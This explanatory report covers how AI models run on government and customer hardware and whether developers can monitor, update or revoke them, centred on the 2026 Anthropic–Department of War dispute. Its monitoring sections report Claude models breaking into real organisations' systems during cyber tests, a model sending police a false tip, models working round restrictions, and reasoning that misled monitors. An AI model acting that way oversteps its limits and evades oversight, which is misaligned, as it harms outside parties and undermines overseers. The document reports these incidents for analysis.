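# AI models run on government and customer hardware, and whether developers can still revoke access

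## What does it mean to run an AI model on your own machines?

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write software and analyse documents. Most customers use a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The customer sends it text over a network and gets text back. Some governments, armed forces, hospitals and companies instead use a delivered model, which runs in their own buildings or on their own equipment and lets them keep their data there. Delivery also changes what the developer can do if the model later proves faulty or the customer uses it in a way the developer forbids.

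The question reached US courts in 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had designated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a "supply chain risk". A senior Department official had written that the company could try to disable its model, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no way to do either. The lawsuits made public an unusual amount of detail about such deployments, much of it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

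### Weights, inference and the API

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has 753 billion weights and is open-weight, meaning anyone may download the file. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes running it on four graphics processors (GPUs) at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The compressed version used there is about 465 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an external hard drive.

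Inference is the engineering term for running a model. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls its two stages prefill and decode. During prefill, the computer processes the whole prompt and produces the first token (a word or piece of a word). During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Both stages read the model's weights without changing them, so the model stays the same until someone replaces it.

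Neither stage needs anything from the developer. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights, enough GPUs and a serving program (good ones are free) can run the model indefinitely. A developer that wants to keep some control has to build in a dependency, such as a licence that expires or a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides the weights from the machine's owner.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer use the model without having its file. The customer's software sends a prompt and an access key to the host's computers, which send back the reply. When the developer is the host, it can count, filter or refuse requests, or cancel the key.

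### One prompt on two routes

Suppose a doctor asks a model to draft a note from a consultation. If the hospital uses OpenAI's API, the prompt leaves the hospital's network and the model runs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI controls the weights and administers the service. By default, it also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include the prompt and the reply, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, although OpenAI reserves the right to resume keeping and reading flagged content for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. The hospital holds its account password, its access key and whatever records its own software saves.

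A cloud company between the developer and the customer splits these roles. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer hands over its model, AWS copies it into accounts that AWS alone operates, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. The developer can still attach conditions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of data retention for the company's most capable models on every platform from June 2026, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to AWS's *Data retention*, however, AWS stores those records on Bedrock and carries out any human review, and Anthropic does not receive them.

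The hospital could also run the model in its own data centre on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or to other unsecured networks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download the software on a connected machine, copy it to a portable drive, carry the drive inside and verify the file's checksum, a short code that reveals whether anything has altered the file. The doctor's prompt then travels only over the internal network, to racks in the same facility. The weights stay on those racks, and the logs also stay on site.

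It is harder to say who holds the administrator's password. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* divides the work among infrastructure operators, who maintain the hardware, install updates and monitor security logs; platform administrators, who decide who may log in; and application operators, who run the individual service. Some of these people may not work for the hospital. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the air-gapped product as "fully managed", so an outside operator may hold the most powerful passwords in a building the customer owns.

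### From public API to open download

Between OpenAI's API and a file that anyone can download lie several arrangements, set out here roughly in order of falling developer control.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | The developer's reach into the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | The developer or its cloud partner | Direct, or through the partner |
| Dedicated government cloud | A cloud company, with restricted staff | Usually through the cloud company |
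| Classified cloud run by a third party | A cloud company, with security-cleared staff | None, unless the cloud company or the government acts for it |
| Customer's data centre | The customer, a contractor or the supplier | Depends on whether the supplier keeps a connection and a password |
| Air-gapped site | The customer or an operator on site | None from outside |
| Phone, vehicle or other device | Whoever has the device | Depends on whether the device connects and accepts updates |
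| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone | None |

The order is only approximate. A phone that goes online every day may take updates more readily than a server in a sealed room. Devices sit lower in the table because the copies are spread across many people's machines. With open weights, the developer does not even have a list of who holds a copy. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments regulate open-weight models, these models cannot be recalled after release, and users can remove their built-in safeguards through further training.

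People confuse "classified" with "on-premises". "Classified" describes the secrecy of the information and the clearance of the people and systems that handle it, while "on-premises" describes whose facility houses the computers. A model can have either property without the other. For example, AWS operates a Top Secret cloud for US intelligence and defence agencies. The cloud is physically isolated and supported by cleared US citizens, and agencies can connect to it from their own premises over dedicated lines. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announces that Anthropic's model became available there, which meant it ran in a classified environment but on a cloud company's system.

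Defence contractors can also choose between their own sites and the cloud for classified work. They already kept Secret-level systems on their own sites when AWS opened a Secret cloud to them in 2026, and Northrop Grumman was the first to move work there, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). Pegatron runs GPUs on its own premises for work that does not involve state secrets. On-premises hardware is not necessarily isolated. Google also sells a "connected" version of its product, in which it manages hardware in the customer's data centre, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*.

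The developer's access depends on whether a network path to the machine exists and who holds the password. The classified cloud is hard to categorize because a cloud partner runs the machines, as with a hosted model, but the developer has no access, as with a delivered one.

### Why customers pay for control

Most institutions that run their own models do so mainly to keep their data confidential. A hospital or ministry that runs its own model does not have to send patient files or internal papers to another company, and Zhang and colleagues give this as a main reason such institutions self-host.

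Continuity is another reason to run a model on your own machines. A hosted service lasts only as long as its host chooses to run it. OpenAI, for example, shut down its video-generation API, the Videos API, on September 24, 2026. Access can also end for political reasons. When President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration immediately announced that USAi, an AI platform for federal agencies, would suspend every Anthropic model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Treasury had none left by the end of the following week. An agency with a private copy would have been under the same order, but a shared platform like USAi lets one operator cut off every agency that uses it at once.

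Some customers run models locally for speed. Google Cloud quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, an IT company, on running Gemini locally for factory maintenance and quality control to avoid the delay of sending requests to the cloud. Zhang and colleagues set demanding targets for a hospital assistant that helps doctors during consultations, requiring a first token within one second and then another every 50 milliseconds. Local machines do not guarantee this speed. In the researchers' test, one GPU served four hospital services. The services with the strictest targets began to miss them above 10 requests a second, and all four missed theirs badly above 12. A hospital is limited to the machines it bought, so it can't spread a surge over more of them as a public cloud can.

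Laws on where data may go also give customers a reason to run models on their own machines. OpenAI offers to store customers' content in a chosen region, and charges 10% more for newer eligible models. In Britain, Canada, Japan and several other countries it offers only storage, so the model may process the content elsewhere. Customers there who are legally required to process data inside the country would need another arrangement.

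The costs are harder to pin down than the reasons. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, use a simple model:

break-even time in months = price of hardware ÷ (monthly API bill avoided − monthly electricity bill)

For small models that fit on a single $2,000 GPU, the GPU paid for itself within about three months. The largest model studied, Kimi-K2, needed 16 GPUs costing $240,000. Running eight hours a day, those GPUs could produce about 507 million tokens a month, which would have cost roughly $3,600 at GPT-5's prices, so breaking even took 69 months. Compared with Claude 4 Opus, which was then far more expensive, it took under nine months.

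In some respects, these estimates understate how long self-hosting takes to recover its cost. They leave out staff and count only the GPUs. Four GPUs of the type used cost $60,000, whereas Zhang and colleagues put a complete server with four of them at about $150,000. The estimates also use API prices from 2025, and every price cut since then lengthens the payback period. But a customer that kept the machines busy day and night would recover the money sooner.

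Peng and colleagues measured real use in 2026. One Pegatron developer worked for 28 days with Claude Opus through the API and then for 28 days with GLM on the company's own GPUs. Including labour and other running costs, the local set-up cost 40.1% less than the Claude set-up if other users shared the GPUs and 43.8% more if the company reserved them for this work. The difference between those two figures comes entirely from how the company allocated the same hardware. The quality of the work also differed, with repairs making up 74.9% of the code changes in the local period and 45.9% with Claude. The study covered only one developer, two different coding tools and Taiwanese prices, so it is weak evidence for general rules, and the repair rate may reflect the model or the tool more than the location of the machine.

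### Three meanings of "revoking access"

Revoking access to a model can mean three different things. The developer might shut off a running model from outside, withhold updates so that the customer has only the version it already holds, or end the licence, which withdraws the legal right to use the model whether or not anyone can stop it running. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can normally do all three at once by closing the customer's account, which is perhaps why people rarely distinguish between them.

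They come apart in the case of Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic gave the US District Court for the Northern District of California evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it is deployed on the Department of War's systems. It had no live shut-off. Updates were a different matter. Anthropic cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program; it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and its cloud providers test the replacement before use. Anthropic could therefore decline to supply the next version. (The government's lawyers came to rest their case on the opposite danger, that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" one.)

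Anthropic's usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical way to enforce. If Anthropic had ended the agreement, the Department might have lost its right to use Claude, but the copy already on its systems would have kept running.

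## Which models can governments run in their own facilities, and on what terms?

AWS runs Claude Gov for the US government in classified clouds, and Palantir, a defence software company, hosts it inside secure military networks, so strictly speaking the government does not run it in its own buildings. A government that wants the weights on its own premises can buy Gemini from Google, install an open-weight model, or negotiate a special arrangement, as Los Alamos National Laboratory did with OpenAI.

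A buyer needs to know who holds the weights, who operates the system, who approves new versions and what happens when the contract ends. Suppliers publish a lot about the first two but very little about the end of the contract.

| Offer | Where the weights are | Who operates the system | Who approves a new version | When the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Classified clouds and military networks | AWS or Palantir | The host and the Department of War | The host and the Department remove it |
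| OpenAI for the Department of War | A cloud that OpenAI has not named | OpenAI runs the safeguards; the cloud operator is unnamed | OpenAI updates its safeguards; no published rule for the model | OpenAI may terminate for breach; no published exit terms |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | The laboratory's supercomputer | The laboratory | No published rule | No published terms |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google-supplied machines on the customer's site | The customer or an outside operator | No published rule; the operator installs it | No terms in Google's product announcement |
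| Gemini from Cirrascale, a reseller | A sealed server | The customer, with Cirrascale's management software | No published rule; Google or Cirrascale supplies it | No published terms; the model disappears at power-off |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron through Palantir | The agency's own machines | The agency, with Palantir's software | The agency | The agency keeps the weights |

### Claude Gov

According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, classified customers reach the Claude Gov models through Bedrock in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions. They arrange access with AWS, which bills them, typically by the token. Anthropic also sells a separate, similarly named application, Claude for Government, which runs inside a Palantir environment approved for sensitive unclassified data. A classified version is in pilot. Anthropic lists no version for a customer's own data centre.

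The military used Claude through Palantir in the operation to capture Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

Anthropic does not decide when a new Claude Gov model goes into service. The cloud provider and the Department test each model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its replies with those of baseline models and people. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback. Customers of the unclassified application get new models faster, usually soon after commercial release. Each agency's administrators choose which models their staff can use.

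The dispute with the Department showed how such an arrangement ends. On March 5, 2026, the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with a transition, but the Department and its contractors had to do the removal. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another is simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, expected the rest to be slow because staff would have to detach Claude from each piece of software built around it, get the replacement through security reviews and learn the replacement's mistakes. She said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

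The supply chain designation that remains in force covers the use of Claude as a direct part of Department of War contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic still sells to other agencies.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day the Department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) confirms the main terms reported in the press. The deployment is "cloud-only", and OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices (equipment in the field, such as vehicles or drones). OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls a safety stack, and keeps full discretion over them. They include classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden categories. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, with cleared safety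 researchers "in the loop".

A "cloud-only" model could run on OpenAI's cloud or another company's. When OpenAI's deal with the Defense Department was announced, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*. If another company operates the classified cloud, the weights are on that company's machines, and OpenAI can access them only as far as the operator and the Department allow. OpenAI expects to run and update classifiers there, which would be much more access than Anthropic had.

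The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Under the clauses that OpenAI has published, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. On that wording alone, the Department could narrow the exclusion by relaxing its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It specifies the January 25, 2023 version of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but its general reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date. OpenAI may be relying on wording it has not released.

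On March 2 OpenAI announced additional language that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The surveillance clause covers "deliberate" tracking, so it could be disputed whether the clause also covers information on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

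OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. In its account of the contract, OpenAI does not describe a transition period or what would happen after termination to any copy of the model in another company's cloud.

### Real control or "safety theater"?

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. OpenAI runs its own safeguards, keeps the model in the cloud and has its own people present. It says other developers had reduced their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports part of this criticism, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

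On February 27 Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a memo that described OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater while investors scramble*. He doubted that the promised "safety layer" would work and accused OpenAI of "placating employees", TechRadar reported. He also questioned the phrase "all lawful use", which is unclear about domestic surveillance. The memo leaked, and Amodei apologised, according to Fortune (2026).

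Amodei wrote the memo as a competitor who had just lost the customer. He wrote it before OpenAI published any of the contract and before the March 2 additions, so he was not judging the final terms. His doubts still deserve an answer, which differs for each safeguard.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That holds for a weapon that has to work without a data link. A weapon with a reliable link could in principle query a model in the cloud, and then the protection would have to come from the contract and the classifiers.

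Classifiers are weaker against surveillance. They can catch a request that openly describes a forbidden use. But a request to find patterns in ten thousand location records looks much the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or Americans, and a classifier may be unable to tell where the data came from. OpenAI's cleared staff could supply some of that context if the Department lets them see it. OpenAI has not published what those staff are allowed to see or whether they can stop anything.

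The main question is who would prevail if OpenAI and the Department disagreed. Suppose the Department's lawyers approve a surveillance programme and OpenAI's classifier blocks it. The Department could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack. OpenAI mentions that discretion in its description of the deal, but the clauses it quotes do not include it, so outsiders cannot tell whose position would prevail.

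A senior Department official told Axios that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Yet a classifier under OpenAI's control could block a request in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing from outside. Perhaps the Department expects OpenAI to block only what is unlawful. Axios had reported earlier that OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed for their Pentagon work to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. OpenAI could do this and still keep its promise not to supply models with "guardrails off" if it replaced its consumer rules with looser ones written for the military.

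"Theater" seems too strong a word for an arrangement in which the developer can run and change its own filters. OpenAI accepted looser written limits than Anthropic had on Claude Gov, but with more technical means to enforce them, while Anthropic had almost none. The evidence for those means is OpenAI's own description, though, and their value depends on terms that neither party has published.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

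OpenAI had already agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a government supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which the company would work with Microsoft to deploy the model on Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos does nuclear weapons research for the Department of Energy and shares Venado with two other nuclear laboratories.

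In May 2025 a company representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, but the laboratory's machines are not connected to the internet.

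OpenAI gave the laboratory the model's weights, which are on a government machine in a government building. Since OpenAI was willing to do this, the cloud-only limit in the later agreement with a different customer was a choice about that customer and its uses. The laboratory's announcement gives no licence period, no update procedure and no duty to return or delete the weights. A new model would presumably require another delivery, which OpenAI would have to agree to make.

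When Venado moved to the secure network, some scientific projects that had been using it lost access. According to Vox, this was a major reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, was "surprised how fast people became dependent" on the model. That dependence makes the missing terms on updates and termination more important.

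### What OpenAI's licence for customer-hosted software proves

In 2026 OpenAI also wrote general terms for software that runs on customers' machines. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a record of changes to the company's terms, dates the new section to June 2. The current wording, in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), covers "software, packages, code, containers, or other modules" that a customer installs on "local machines, private cloud infrastructure, or other customer-managed systems". (A container bundles a program with the other files it needs.)

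The customer may copy and use these materials during the contract but may not modify them or pass them on. The licence ends with the contract, or earlier if OpenAI gives written notice. The customer must then "permanently delete the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof".

The section does not prove that OpenAI now sells a model for private data centres. It never mentions models or weights, and it allows customers to use the materials solely "with or connecting to the Services". That fits a coding tool or connector that sends requests to OpenAI's computers better than it fits a model on an air-gapped network. The wording could perhaps cover such a model, because the materials may include "data" and another clause treats them as part of the services, but that would be only weak evidence that OpenAI offers one.

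The section shows that OpenAI has standard language for ending a customer's right to software the customer has already installed. The customer must delete the software, but OpenAI has to rely on the customer to do so, because the section gives it no right to inspect the customer's machines and does not require the customer to certify the deletion.

### Gemini in the customer's building

Google sells Gemini as a regular product for use on private premises. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says that Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped version of Distributed Cloud, while the connected version runs Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* specifies "dedicated Google-managed hardware", so a buyer who wants Gemini may need to confirm whose hardware it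 would run on. In April 2026 Google made its latest Gemini Flash models available in preview on the connected version. It already supported Gemini on the air-gapped version, which has US authorisation for Secret and Top Secret missions, according to Google Cloud.

The weights therefore reach the customer's building, but on machines that Google chose and configured. Google's announcement does not cover what happens when the contract ends, including whether Google collects the machines, whether someone wipes them first, and whether the model keeps working in the meantime.

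Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells Gemini, offers a smaller system that runs the model on a single Dell server with eight GPUs, owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the arrangement in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the machine's protections, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version, the customer connects the server to Google over a private link, or Cirrascale replaces the server.

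According to this account, a customer can own the machine without ever having a copy of the weights that it could move elsewhere. These are a seller's claims about a product that was then in preview. Driggers did not explain how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut, which a hospital or military command would need to know before relying on the server.

The French developer Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere also offer private deployments. Frontier's *Sovereign AI* (2026), a buyer's guide, lists both among its primary suppliers. They may appeal to European and Canadian ministries partly because they are not American companies subject to orders from the US government.

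### Open weights, and the price of independence

An agency that wants to keep its model whatever happens to the supplier needs open weights or a contract that gives it nearly the same control. In June 2026, Palantir began offering US agencies custom models built on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models. An agency can run these models on its own isolated machines, train them on its own data and own the resulting weights, according to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026). It can also keep improving them with feedback from its own operations, without waiting for a developer to release an update.

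Even if the agency owns the weights, it still depends on Palantir, whose software manages deployment, controls which data the model may use, isolates the system and keeps the audit records. An agency that left Palantir would keep its model but would have to replace much of the software around it. Kahn expected that kind of work to be the slow part of removing Claude.

The agency may also have to accept a less capable model. VentureBeat reports that institutions that would not send their data to a public cloud long had to use less capable open models, but it does not quantify the difference. Pegatron's trial also suggests a gap, since repairs made up a larger share of the work with GLM than with Claude, but the evidence is weak because the trial involved one developer using two different tools.

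How much an agency would lose by choosing Nemotron probably depends on the task. Training the model on the agency's own data might make up some of the difference on narrow tasks.

The size of the gap also affects what a developer gains by withholding updates. A government that already held the developer's best public model could keep using that copy until an open-weight model caught up. It would then need time to test and approve the replacement, and could keep using the old model in the meantime.

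## How do monitoring, updates and cut-off change when the developer no longer hosts the model?

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, update it and switch it off. Once the model runs on someone else's machines, the developer loses most of these powers. Some safeguards remain in the weights, and others can run on the customer's machines, but the customer or its contractor then controls them.

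### How developers monitor a hosted model

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and the result of that training is part of the weights. Other safeguards run outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during the conversation. When one detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it stops Fable 5 from answering. The user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

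Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and a developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock something within the margin, such as a routine security check, without reaching anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, meaning one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

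This caution hinders people doing legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, after learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it.

Developers also review logs after the fact. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one campaign that the team identified and disrupted. When investigators tie an account to an attack, the developer can ban the account, which disables its password and access keys. The attacker may open another account, so investigators also look for details that accounts share, such as a payment card, a target or an unusual way of wording prompts.

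Some misuse is visible only across accounts. Suppose an attacker splits a break-in among twenty accounts, using one to ask how a certain login page works, another to request a script that tries passwords, and a third to get help sorting a list of files. Each request could come from an ordinary programmer. Someone who can search all twenty accounts might notice that the requests concern the same company and were made in the same week.

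This kind of search requires the developer to keep customers' data for a while, which many customers dislike. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days "carries real costs" with customers, but said it needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks. The search also has gaps. AWS keeps the records for Claude on Bedrock, so an attacker who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API would leave part of the trail with each company.

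### What Anthropic found in its own logs, and how late

In 2026 Anthropic published several reviews of its models' behaviour during tests and internal use. They give an unusually clear idea of what a developer can learn from logs it holds.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began the first review, a search of the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration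 had left the connection open.

Anthropic identified all three incidents by the second day of the search. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. Anthropic had reached only two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

The search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic reported in September that staff had found it in August among additional transcripts, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

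Because Anthropic had both the logs and the model, it could also investigate why the break-ins happened. In July it had mainly blamed the faulty set-up, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, still took offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

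A less serious case also took months to surface. On July 18, while making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in their records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

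Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some involved US government websites. The company judged these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact.

All of this happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, and the models in the break-ins ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, so a developer may catch such behaviour sooner in customers' sessions. If the classifiers miss something, though, the records may be gone before anyone looks. The delays here ranged from about ten weeks to seven months, while Anthropic's retention rule for customers' data covers 30 days unless the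 company has another reason to keep the records.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when researchers tested them on the earlier incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

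### What Anthropic can see on Claude Gov

Anthropic could not carry out a search like this for Claude Gov, because it cannot see the Department of War's prompts and the monitoring software does much less than the commercial version. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot access them. The software also cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The model would process a prompt with a very high score like any other, and the score would matter only if someone at the Department or one of its contractors read it and acted.

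The model may still refuse a request, since its training is in the weights. But Anthropic would not learn that it had refused, or that a user had found a way round the refusal.

Monitoring can be stronger than this even when a model runs on other people's machines. A classifier is itself a model, so a customer's computers can run one beside the main model and let it block requests. OpenAI says its own agreement with the Department provides for classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates. On an isolated network, however, the customer or its contractor would decide how strict the classifier is, whether it stays on and who reads its alerts.

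The Department has good reasons to keep a supplier out of its logs. Prompts from military planners could reveal targets and timing, and a second set of records at Anthropic would give foreign spies another place to look for that information. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. But a clearance only makes a company eligible to handle secrets, and the customer still decides which ones the company needs to see.

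A drawback of customer hosting is that the people who know the model best can't look for problems. In the break-ins that Anthropic found, the organisations it first reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic went looking because of a competitor's report, and it had researchers who could work out what had gone wrong. If Claude Gov behaved similarly, only the Department and its contractors could find out from the records. They could send Anthropic a transcript, as they already send feedback on new versions, but they would first have to notice the problem and be willing to share it.

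Without logs, a developer has to learn how customers use its model from conversations and the press, which can also cause friction. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to one of the Department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the court, the record does not show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop the use. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection.

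### How quickly a hosted model changes

A developer can change a hosted service without changing the main model. After researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, which made the service less convenient for customers who had never tried to get past the safeguards.

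Whole models also change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, twelve weeks after Fable 5, and adjusted its safeguards at the same time.

### Why a delivered model stays the same

In a memorandum on the supply chain risk, Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. But according to the evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade or change on its own.

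The weights change only in training, when software compares the model's output with what the developer wants, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this a vast number of times. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, other software has usually saved the text and added it to the new prompt.

A static model's answers can still change if its setup changes, for example when an operator rewrites the standing instructions that precede every prompt, connects the model to a new database or lets it use another program. The model also becomes dated. It may give the same answer about an enemy's equipment or a drug's side effects long after the facts have changed. Engineers also call this drift, but it results from changes in the world, and the remedy is to give the model new information or replace it.

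Anthropic cannot correct one of Claude's behaviours by editing a line of code, as developers often can with ordinary software. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training the model to stop one mistake can change how it handles unrelated requests.

Some developers distribute a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, which the operator loads on top of the existing weights. This avoids copying hundreds of gigabytes for every change. The adapter may still change the model's behavior in unexpected places, so a careful customer would test the adjusted model almost as thoroughly as a new one.

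The old version of Claude Gov keeps running until the cloud providers and the Department have tested its replacement and the Department has approved it.

### Stability against late fixes

A hospital or military command can benefit greatly when nothing changes without its permission. Staff get to know the model's mistakes, other software can rely on the format of its answers, and last month's test results still apply to the model in use. Customers whose model is hosted by the developer may have to check all of this again whenever the developer changes something.

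The newest version can also be less safe than older ones. In Anthropic's simulation of the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Mythos 5 was also the most prone of all the models tested, including older ones, to attack outside parties or leave its test environment. Customers could have avoided the worst of this behavior by skipping Mythos 5, but any that installed it and then refused further updates would still be running it.

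These figures come from an artificial exercise in which the model's task was to break into a computer, and Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world. They are weak evidence of how often a model would cause trouble while summarising reports. Still, they show how much two versions released a few months apart can differ, so a customer may want to test a new version before accepting it.

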